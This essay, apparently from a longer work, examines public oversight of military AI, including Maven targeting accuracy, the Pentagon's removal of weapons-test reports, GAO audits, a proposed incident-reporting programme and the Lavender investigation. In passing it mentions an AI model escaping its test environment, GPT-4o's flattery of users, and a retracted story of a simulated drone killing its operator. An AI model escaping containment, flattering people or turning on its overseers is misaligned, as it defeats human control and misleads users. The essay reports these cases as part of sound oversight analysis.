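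An enemy would most like to know about the targets a recognition system misses, especially in which weather or under what camouflage, because that shows how to hide. It is more useful for citizens to know what share of flagged vehicles are civilian and how many of those the human reviewers catch. An army could publish both figures as yearly ranges and keep the breakdown by sensor and terrain secret. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven recognised tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and less than 30% of the time in snow. The army had good reason to keep the snow figure secret, but much less reason to withhold the average. An enemy who learns that false alarms are common might plant more decoys, though armies already use them.

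### Gaps in the law

American law doesn't require the Department of Defense to publish even a list of its AI systems. Civilian agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and they listed more than 1,700 in 2024, but the Advancing American AI Act exempts the department. In its late 2024 *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office acknowledged the exemption and added, "we remain committed to transparency". The office was building an internal inventory and promised to post updates on its work to identify AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety.

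An internal list would make publication easy. Some of its entries must be secret, but the office's statement mentions approved medical devices, and there is little reason to classify a diagnostic tool in a military hospital. The department could publish the unclassified entries and the number of classified ones, so the public would know how many entries are secret without learning what they are.

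The Defense Department's frontier AI office has become less open about its leadership. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's redesigned website named only two of its leaders. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source said that the last known director had left the post. A former military official told Vincent that "transparency is a must" for a system so deeply involved in planning missions. Legislators and reporters need a programme manager's name to know whom to question, and the name is of little use to an enemy.

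The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The drafters excluded these systems because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and because they considered international law a better framework for weapons. The Act does apply when police borrow a military system for civilian work, and it covers products sold for both military and civilian purposes. But it doesn't require a European army to tell its citizens anything about a system that only proposes military targets.

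### The mosaic argument and the testing reports

In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon took its weapons-testing reports out of public view, although they had never been classified. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work before the armed forces buy them in bulk, and the office reports its findings every year. On 30 July it removed the links to 25 years of these reports, according to the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, summarising a Bloomberg story, attributes the order to the office's director, Amy Henninger. Readers now officially need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues after a background check.

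Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the official reason, which is that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. This is the mosaic argument, that officials should withhold individually harmless facts that would together reveal a secret.

The argument is sound in principle. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb largely from public sources and interviews. The government went to court to stop a magazine from printing the result, but gave up when others published similar material. AI strengthens the argument because it makes it easier to combine facts. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, which is too many for an analyst to consider one by one but manageable for software. An adversary needs only a few revealing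 pairs, even if almost all of them reveal nothing.

But almost any fact could be part of some mosaic. In a 2005 article on the theory, Pozen warned that agencies could use it to make speculative claims that courts would find hard to reject. Obama's order sensibly allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if it reveals an additional connection that would itself meet the harm test and that the separate facts do not reveal. The Pentagon named no such connection in its quoted explanation. It didn't have to, because it moved the reports behind a login instead of classifying them.

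The removal was also a poor way to stop a foreign intelligence service. Greg Williams of POGO told Responsible Statecraft that the Pentagon had taken down only the pages that led to the reports. On 17 August many of the files were still at their old addresses, and POGO has since collected copies for anyone to read. Any state able to run the AI analysis that the Pentagon fears could have downloaded the reports years ago. The removal was most likely to stop voters and local reporters who didn't know where to look. Obama's order lets an agency reclassify documents it has declassified and released only if it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. These reports were never classified, so the rule doesn't strictly cover them, but they would plainly have failed it.

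The critics' best reply is legal. In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out that the testing office must by law give Congress an unclassified version of its report with no controls on who may read it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). POGO cites a second law, which requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website, and a general wish for better security doesn't override either law.

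Other critics question the department's motive. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that Hegseth had cut the office's staff by about 74% the year before, and quotes a budget analyst who found it "suspicious" that the cuts preceded a request for a huge increase in military spending. The timing is only circumstantial evidence. A better reason to doubt that AI is the whole explanation is that the department had tried something similar before. Breaking Defense reported during the Biden administration that the office had moved many details of weapons' performance into a version for officials and lawmakers only. According to Responsible Statecraft, it abandoned the effort after a public backlash.

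Warren and Norcross asked the department to restore the reports and to answer their questions by 26 August. By early December, the department had not announced that it would restore them. An official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public. The mosaic argument is much stronger for future reports because nobody has copied them yet, but the department could use its own AI to find combinations of details in a draft that expose a weakness, then remove or delay those passages. The public would still learn that a weapon had failed its test. This matters for AI in particular because the Pentagon is turning the Maven Smart System into a formal acquisition programme, and its failures should appear in an independent test report.

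### Commercial models on classified networks

Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, through the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the arrangement broke down in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that attack without human intervention. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco sided with Anthropic, but in September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

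In May the Pentagon announced deals for classified work with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. According to the Washington Examiner, the companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

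When the military adapts a commercial model for a classified network, the public system card still describes only the commercial version. Secrecy also makes faults harder to correct. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery by posting examples of it. A soldier who notices a similar fault in a secret system can report it up the chain of command, but can't show it to users elsewhere or to independent researchers.

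The public learned about the disputed uses because a supplier refused to allow them and the disagreement became public. Suppliers that accept any lawful use have less to object to. What the law permits then matters more, and government lawyers may decide that in secret opinions. A short public summary of each contract's limits would not reveal any operations.

Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. The remarks Vincent quotes include no figures, so they are closer to advertising than to measurement. Military AI is not necessarily ahead of what citizens can buy. One official, describing the department's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not yet build agents or connect to an inbox. The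 twelvefold gap is one person's estimate, but the government's version was evidently weaker in this case.

Governments can also influence the models that the public does get. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that partly covered secure deployment of frontier models (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*). A memo the same month called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Whitford (2026, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*) reported that by July, companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government disclosed of its influence on releases, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated.

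If officials ask a company to delay a model or remove an ability, customers see only a late or weaker product. They can't tell whether the cause was a real danger, a commercial decision or political pressure. The findings of a review may deserve classification, particularly if they describe a new way to attack computer systems. But officials shouldn't classify the fact that a review took place, the name of the agency, the length of the delay or whether the company had to comply. Publishing those facts would let the public know that information was being withheld without revealing its content. It would also give companies some protection against an agency that pressured them for improper reasons.

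### Using AI to classify and declassify

On 5 October 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI in the classification process. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a small deployment is to begin within six months, using tools the Air Force developed. If it works, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. In his memo, Feinberg says present procedures lead to incorrect classifications and slow the release of information, which he admits has cost the department public trust. The department did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

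AI could help with the volume. The department has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper. One reviewer reading a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 1,200 years to finish it. If software could reliably handle the easiest 90% of pages, a team of 40 could finish the rest in about three years. The CIA is already trying such tools. In July 2025 it showed several to the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

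Even if the software wrongly cleared only one page in 10,000, it would release 14,000 pages by mistake from a backlog of 140 million. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification but might also spread it faster, and that quicker declassification could give adversaries more pieces to combine. The department withdrew its testing reports over this last danger, so it may set its software to be cautious. Officials get into trouble for releasing a secret page but rarely for withholding a harmless one, so software trained on their past decisions would probably overclassify. It would also repeat the faults in the classification guides.

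The trial's results should therefore include the rates at which the software wrongly released pages and wrongly withheld them. Human reviewers outside the department could estimate both from a random sample. Publishing the rates would reveal no secrets, and without the second one nobody could tell whether the software was releasing more records or just withholding them faster.

Speed won't help where officials don't want to release something. The declassification board has been pressing for the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence on al-Qaeda that presidents received before the 11 September 2001 attacks. A person could read it in half an hour, and the commission that investigated the attacks wanted it released, but it was still classified more than two decades later. Military AI also becomes outdated much faster than paper archives. Under Obama's order, an official who can't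 name an earlier date normally sets declassification for 10 years ahead, but can choose up to 25. Records about a targeting system classified in 2026 could therefore stay secret until 2051, far too late to help anyone decide whether the army should use it.

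## How legislatures and auditors track military AI

In oversight by proxy, elected representatives and auditors examine classified material that citizens may not see, and report as much of it to the public as they are allowed to. Citizens then rely partly on their word to judge the government.

Oversight by proxy can leave the public uninformed even when the proxy does the job well. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the US director of national intelligence whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew the agency was collecting phone records in bulk, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. Voters learned about the collection from a leak that June. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say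 in the chamber, but a member who reveals a secret there can lose a committee seat and the access that comes with it.

### What a proxy needs

A useful proxy has access to the facts, enough expertise to understand them, independence from the people it examines, and a way to tell the public what it finds.

Members of Congress can see classified material without a security clearance, but the Pentagon has considerable control over which members see what. For its most secret programmes, the defence secretary can limit reports to the leaders of four committees, eight of the 535 members. Committees can respond by withholding money. The defence act for 2026 held back a quarter of Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between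 Congress and the Pentagon.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a legal right to their records and can sue to get them. But it can't examine records the Defense Department doesn't have. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force told GAO its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data and algorithms. The Marine Corps said the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where outsiders can check the least.

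AI expertise is scarce. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and GAO has since built up a science and technology team. In its AI strategy, GAO (2026) rated its progress in using AI as "foundational" or "developing" in all five areas it assessed, and advanced in none. An agency can audit software it doesn't use, but practical experience would help. Auditors also can't rely much on other agencies' experience. GAO reviewed AI purchasing at the Pentagon and other agencies and found that they were not yet systematically collecting lessons from what they had bought.

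GAO is fairly independent because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove that person early. The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and has less protection. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* AI services and governance, which Inspector General Robert Storch announced in November 2024, found that the AI office was overdue with both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. Ten weeks later President Trump dismissed Storch along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. Nothing suggests that the AI evaluation was the reason, but the dismissals show how quickly an inspector general can be removed.

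Not all reports on military AI reach the public in full. GAO published its entire October 2026 audit, but the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) redacted parts of its evaluation, and other reports may never come out. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to review the security of its AI, including gaps in its defences, and to report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The act doesn't require a public version. A list of unrepaired gaps should stay secret, but the committees could safely say whether the report arrived on time and whether the number of gaps was growing.

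### The GAO audit

GAO wrote its October audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, in response to a 2024 request from a Senate committee. The audit examines the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the department calls Responsible AI. The approach is based on ethical principles from 2020 and a 2022 plan that divides the work into 64 lines of effort. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

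GAO surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Threat Reduction Agency and two intelligence agencies about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports most of their answers.

| Question about the project | Answers from ten organisations |
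|---|---|
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | 9 had done this or begun to |
| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | 7 had taken steps |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

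The organisations did better at setting up committees than at the work those committees are meant to supervise. The seriousness of the problem depends heavily on which projects the four offices that had not identified risks were running, since an unexamined target-recognition system is a much bigger problem than an unexamined paperwork assistant. GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department. The offices responsible for the projects also supplied the answers, and a survey can't show whether a system works.

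The survey answers were old by the time citizens could read them. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, though it updated its project summaries until March 2026. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every 131 days, the rate METR reports, it grew more than ninefold between the end of the survey and the publication of the audit.

The findings about the central office are more damaging, and they don't depend on a small sample. In April 2026, the office's own records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort as unfinished. The council that coordinates work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny, people in four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council still has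 no charter, so nothing requires it to keep meeting.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had authority for ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. The department had reported 378 AI uses by then, or 126 per specialist, although the military services do most of the work themselves. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

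GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email, and GAO has set no completion date. GAO can't order the Pentagon to act, so it also suggested that Congress consider requiring the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI. Those earlier recommendations have had mixed results. After a 2022 audit, the department put the principles of GAO's accountability framework into its 2023 AI strategy, and GAO counted that recommendation as met. A later set of recommendations on the AI workforce led to a corrective action plan in 2024, but GAO still lists one of them as partially addressed.

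A deeper weakness is that GAO measured the department against guidance that the department wrote and can change. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy specified that Responsible AI should use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under this definition, a supplier's refusal to allow some uses, which many people would call a safeguard, is an obstacle to responsible AI. The Pentagon could finish all 64 lines of effort under looser rules and pass the next audit with less protection. Congress could prevent this by writing the standards into law.

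Even so, the audit gave citizens facts they could not get elsewhere. The Pentagon is exempt from publishing an AI inventory, so the total of 378 is one of the few official figures on how widely it uses AI. Officials told GAO the true number was probably higher.

### Following Maven through the records

Citizens can check some military spending themselves through budget and contract records. The Pentagon announces its large contracts every weekday. After a 90-day delay, a public website lists what it has committed to pay on each one. The yearly budget documents show the funding requested for each unclassified programme.

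In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which suggests targets. A year later it raised the limit by $795 million, to $1.275 billion through 2029. Someone reading these contract notices could have seen, well before the war in Iran, that the system was moving from trial to routine use. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, also notes that the limit nearly tripled.

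The $1.275 billion is a ceiling, and the Army pays only for what it orders, so the total could be much lower. Even if the Army spent all of it over five years, it would spend $255 million a year, or about one dollar in every 4,000 of a $1 trillion defence budget. Software is cheap compared with ships and aircraft, so a citizen who ranked programmes by cost would put Maven far down the list even if it influenced many strikes.

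These public records also have gaps. In 2023 Maven's work on satellite and drone imagery moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose budget is classified. Google's part in the original project was hard to find because the company was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a lesser-known firm. A search for "artificial intelligence" could also miss programs because of their names. Maven began as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and Soldier Systems (2026) reports that the office now supporting the Maven Smart System is called the Super Intelligence Office. The records also don't show how often the software is wrong.

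### Spending, contractors and missing facts

Toh and Ayoub tried to do the same for the whole department, estimating from spending forecasts that AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. The figure is useful mainly as a sign of scale. Their examples include an Army contract of up to $22 billion with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, which never produced an effective prototype, and $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, in which AI is only one component. They acknowledge that AI spending is hard to isolate. The Pentagon's request for $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026, for instance, covers much besides AI but leaves out AI that predicts when vehicles need repair.

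Toh and Ayoub's evidence about contractors is firmer because it comes from procurement data. Palantir and the drone maker Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable companies. Toh and Ayoub also argue that industry leaders have gained influence over how the military buys, tests and oversees products in which they have a financial stake. A later example comes from Bot Mutiny, which reports that in September 2026 Hegseth named Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX sells AI to the Pentagon, as leaders of a study called Project Meridian. Such people know the technology better than most officials do, so it is reasonable to consult them, but their expertise is a poor reason to let them help oversee their own products.

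The most serious complaint in the Brennan report is that Congress and the public often lack basic facts, such as which kinds of AI the Pentagon is adopting, how well they work and whether their use complies with the laws of war. Even the number of projects is unclear. GAO reported at least 685 in 2021, Toh and Ayoub cite a count of more than 800 unclassified projects in 2023, and the department's total in 2026 was 378 uses. Since military AI has surely not shrunk by half, the counts must define a project differently or rest on incomplete reporting. Nobody can measure growth until the department uses the same definition every year.

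Toh and Ayoub want rules and oversight at every stage of a system's life, from purchase and training to later refinement and use in the field. They also want the military to test whether new systems are safe, effective and compatible with fundamental rights. Hegseth has instead made deep cuts to the offices that test weapons and assess the risk to civilians. He argues that the old process was "unacceptably slow" while rivals were moving quickly. That complaint is reasonable when procedures delay a useful system for years, but commanders also rely on testing to find out whether a system is useful. Toh and Ayoub mention that American start-ups sent Ukraine drones that were error-prone and could be defeated by fairly basic jamming.

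Public hearings rarely fill the gaps. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) quotes Hegseth telling senators that AI gave an advantage in "any number of capabilities", including "targeting cycles". Some Democrats on the committee worried that safeguards were missing. A senator who wanted specifics would have had to ask for a number, such as the share of suggested targets that reviewers reject, and agree with the department beforehand that the answer could be public.

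### The proposed incident programme

Congress has no regular count of military AI incidents. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme to produce one, as part of the defence authorisation act for 2027. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft.

Under the Pentagon draft, an incident would occur when an AI system caused unintended harm or foreseeably could have, operated outside its approved guardrails, or performed materially worse than before. People could also report vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that might affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour. The draft is much broader than California's SB 53, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack. Under the draft, a model's escape from its test environment would count as an incident even if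 it hurt no one.

Such a broad definition could make the important reports hard to find. Whenever target-recognition software flags a civilian vehicle in an exercise, the mistake could foreseeably cause harm, so one exercise might produce dozens of reports. A count of only the mistakes that human reviewers missed would be smaller and would better measure the danger. The draft leaves such choices to the department, so two offices could count the same event differently.

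The defense secretary would choose an official to receive the reports. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could use a protected channel, with procedures to guard classified and proprietary information. The programme would share lessons learned, but Wiley mentions no public report or yearly total. The law firm also questions how well the draft would protect contractors, since it bars contract penalties only if they are based on the report "alone".

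After a serious crash, the US Air Force holds a confidential safety investigation, which encourages witnesses to admit mistakes, and a separate accident investigation, whose report it normally publishes. It also publishes the number of serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours. An AI programme could likewise keep individual reports secret and publish the number of serious incidents per 100,000 hours of use. Voters could then see whether the systems were becoming safer, and an enemy would learn very little from the rate.

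The proposal is not yet law. The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) notes that the two chambers released separate versions that day. The incident programme will exist only if both chambers pass a text that includes it. The contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include a section on the availability of the weapons-testing office's annual reports, which the Pentagon removed from its website in July.

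### Reports to Congress that AI helps to write

Much of what legislators know about the armed forces comes from reports that the law requires the Pentagon to send them. Some of these now start as AI drafts. At a Hudson Institute event in Washington on 12 June 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described loading "all the papers" into an AI tool and having it draft a yearly report to Congress. With the tool, staff needed five hours instead of 200, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026) adds that Michael gave this as an example of how the department had adopted AI through GenAI.mil.

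This approach has some merit because Congress demands many reports, a late report can miss the vote it was meant to inform, and tired officials also make mistakes. If the five hours covered only the first draft and experts then spent a week working on it, Congress might get a better report than before.

But Michael presented five hours as the time for the job. If a report contained 300 factual statements, staff would have one minute to check each, even if they did nothing else. Omissions are a danger as well as invented figures, because a committee can question a wrong number but will probably never ask about a failed test that the draft left out. The 200 hours also included research. An official who has to write about a programme must call people to find out what happened, and may discover a problem that appears in none of the papers.

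Using AI to draft reports about military AI also raises a conflict of interest. Google supplied one of the first models on GenAI.mil and sells AI to the military, so its model could draft a report on how well Google's own products perform. Nobody has shown that models are biased towards their makers' products, but Congress could guard against the risk by requiring each report to state which parts AI drafted and which official checked them against the original records. GAO could then test a sample.

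### What states have agreed to publish

International agreements on military AI call for very little public disclosure. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and publish them in a report. Citizens can learn from the report what their government thinks about military AI in general, but not which systems it has, because the assembly didn't ask for that information.

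Since the early 1990s, the UN Register of Conventional Arms has invited states to declare every year how many tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other major weapons they import and export. It now has a category for armed drones. Many states don't reply, and because the register counts machines, it doesn't distinguish a drone that picks out its own targets from one that a pilot steers.

A separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has produced three declarations. About sixty states endorsed each of the first two, at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. China endorsed the first but not the second. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. It encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security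 permits. Each government decides what that condition allows, so a state could publish nothing and still comply.

The United States launched its own political declaration at the Hague summit. It calls for the methods, data and documentation behind military AI to be transparent to, and auditable by, the relevant defence personnel. That would help with the opaque commercial models the Air Force complained about, but it doesn't give voters or legislators access to any of this information.

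A national parliament can press the government harder. In 2023 a committee of Britain's House of Lords investigated AI in weapon systems, taking public evidence from officers, lawyers, engineers and ministers, and published its findings that December as *Proceed with Caution*. The committee accepted that some details must stay secret, but warned the government not to use secrecy to escape accountability and asked it to give Parliament enough information to examine its policy. It also asked for an official definition of an autonomous weapon, to make clear what the policy covered, but the government declined to adopt one. Without a definition, ministers can truthfully deny having such weapons whatever the army buys, and Parliament can't ask how many there are. The arguments made to the inquiry and the government's answers are on the public record for any citizen to read.

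### China and Russia

China and Russia publish almost nothing comparable. China announces one main figure for its defence budget each year, without a breakdown that would show spending on AI. Its military auditors answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and publish no audits of AI programmes. Russia keeps about 30% of its federal budget secret, including most of the detail on weapons.

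Purchasing notices are the best substitute for legislative and audit reports on China's military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed about 66,000 of the Chinese military's public procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated the military's AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year, similar to the American figure at the time. The records left out secret purchases, and China has since made many notices harder to access from abroad. For Russia, outsiders depend mostly on official boasts, leaked documents and drone wreckage in Ukraine.

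As a result, most of the documented failures of military AI oversight are American or British. This doesn't show that those countries supervise their systems worst, since they may only publish more of what their auditors find. American officials sometimes argue that openness helps rivals who publish nothing, and they are right about technical details. But a rival gains little from knowing that a council stopped meeting or that seven jobs were unfilled, and Congress can't fix either problem until someone reports it.

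## Journalists and whistleblowers

Public-interest journalism finds and publishes facts that citizens need, including facts that powerful people would prefer to hide. A newspaper can publish what neither a company nor a government agreed to release. By contrast, system cards contain only what a company chose or had to disclose, Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment, and congressional auditors can't publish classified findings. Journalists often depend on whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public.

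In 1971 the US Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and American courts have rarely blocked publication since. Reporters have less freedom in some other democracies, such as Israel, where outlets must submit many security stories to a military censor. Even in the United States, the law protects publishers much better than their sources, who may lose their jobs or go to prison.

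### Checking claims about hidden systems

Reporters can't test a classified system or an unreleased model, so they compare the accounts of people who have used it, look for documents, request government records and ask outside experts whether the claims make sense.

Several sources are better than one only if they learned the facts separately. Ten engineers who heard about a model at the same staff meeting are in effect one source. When the sources are anonymous, like the two dozen or more behind Mills's report on unreleased models, readers can't tell how many of them learned the facts separately. Documents are better evidence because the organisation that wrote them has to explain them.

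Journalists occasionally obtain an AI system itself through a records request. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the software that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to predict welfare fraud, along with its training data, and published its findings with the magazine *Wired* in 2023. The reporters could change one detail about an imaginary claimant and see how it affected the risk score. Being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score. Armies rarely release this much information, and freedom-of-information laws generally don't apply to private AI companies.

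In 2023, US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator for stopping it from hitting targets. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running such a simulation. Many outlets had relied on one senior, named source without finding a second witness or a document. Experts could have told them only that the story was plausible, and it spread partly because it was plausible.

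### The Lavender investigation

*‘Lavender’* (2024) is the best-known investigation of military AI. +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published it that April with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The reporters interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to choose targets. They also obtained slides and video from a 2023 lecture by an Israeli intelligence commander, and drew on a book the head of that commander's unit had written under a pen name.

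According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched the population for people with similar features. The book's examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

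About two weeks into the war, army staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system's lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of about 87% to 93% for the true figure. A larger problem is that the check covered only one cut-off score. A senior officer told the reporters that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores. Those people were presumably less likely to be militants, so accuracy would have fallen as pressure for targets rose. A source who had worked with the data scientists also said the training data included civil defence workers, which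 made the system more likely to mark civilians.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to *The Guardian*. It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person was one.

In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. It supported much of the earlier account but suggested that human checks had varied more.

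| Subject | First investigation | Army's reply | Later reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people on how likely they are to be militants | It is a database, and no AI system makes such predictions | It produces a percentage score |
| Human checks | Often about 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | An analyst must check every target | Vetting could take three minutes to five hours, but at times soldiers confirmed only that the target was male, and some checked nothing |
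| Civilian deaths the army would accept to kill a junior militant | Up to 15 or 20 | Commanders assess each strike separately | About 15, according to soldiers' testimony to the group Breaking the Silence; 20, according to *The New York Times* |

The army's denial of any predictive system is hard to accept, because in the 2023 lecture its own commander had described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

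The conflicting accounts of checking times are easier to reconcile. The 20-second figure came from one officer describing one stage of the war, and other units may have taken longer. The Post reported that the army at first required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, then reduced this to one when the war began. One person familiar with the work accepted that reduction but said that soldiers sometimes skipped the checks entirely.

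The agreement between news organisations is good evidence, but perhaps weaker than it looks, because soldiers who talk to one newspaper may also talk to another, or to Breaking the Silence. Readers can't check for this overlap when the sources are anonymous. The Post's sources had a strong reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But RUSI, a British defence research institute, cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

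The army publicised some of its AI, announcing in November 2023 that a system called the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. But the public learned from insiders how often Lavender was wrong and how little time some officers spent checking its output. Voters need those two facts to judge such a system, and the army could have published them without naming any targets.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

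In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

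Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces chief executive Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published a second story based on the documents. Gizmodo noted that some employees had only a week to decide and that Altman had reportedly signed some of the papers containing the equity provisions. His signature made his explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he had read the provisions.

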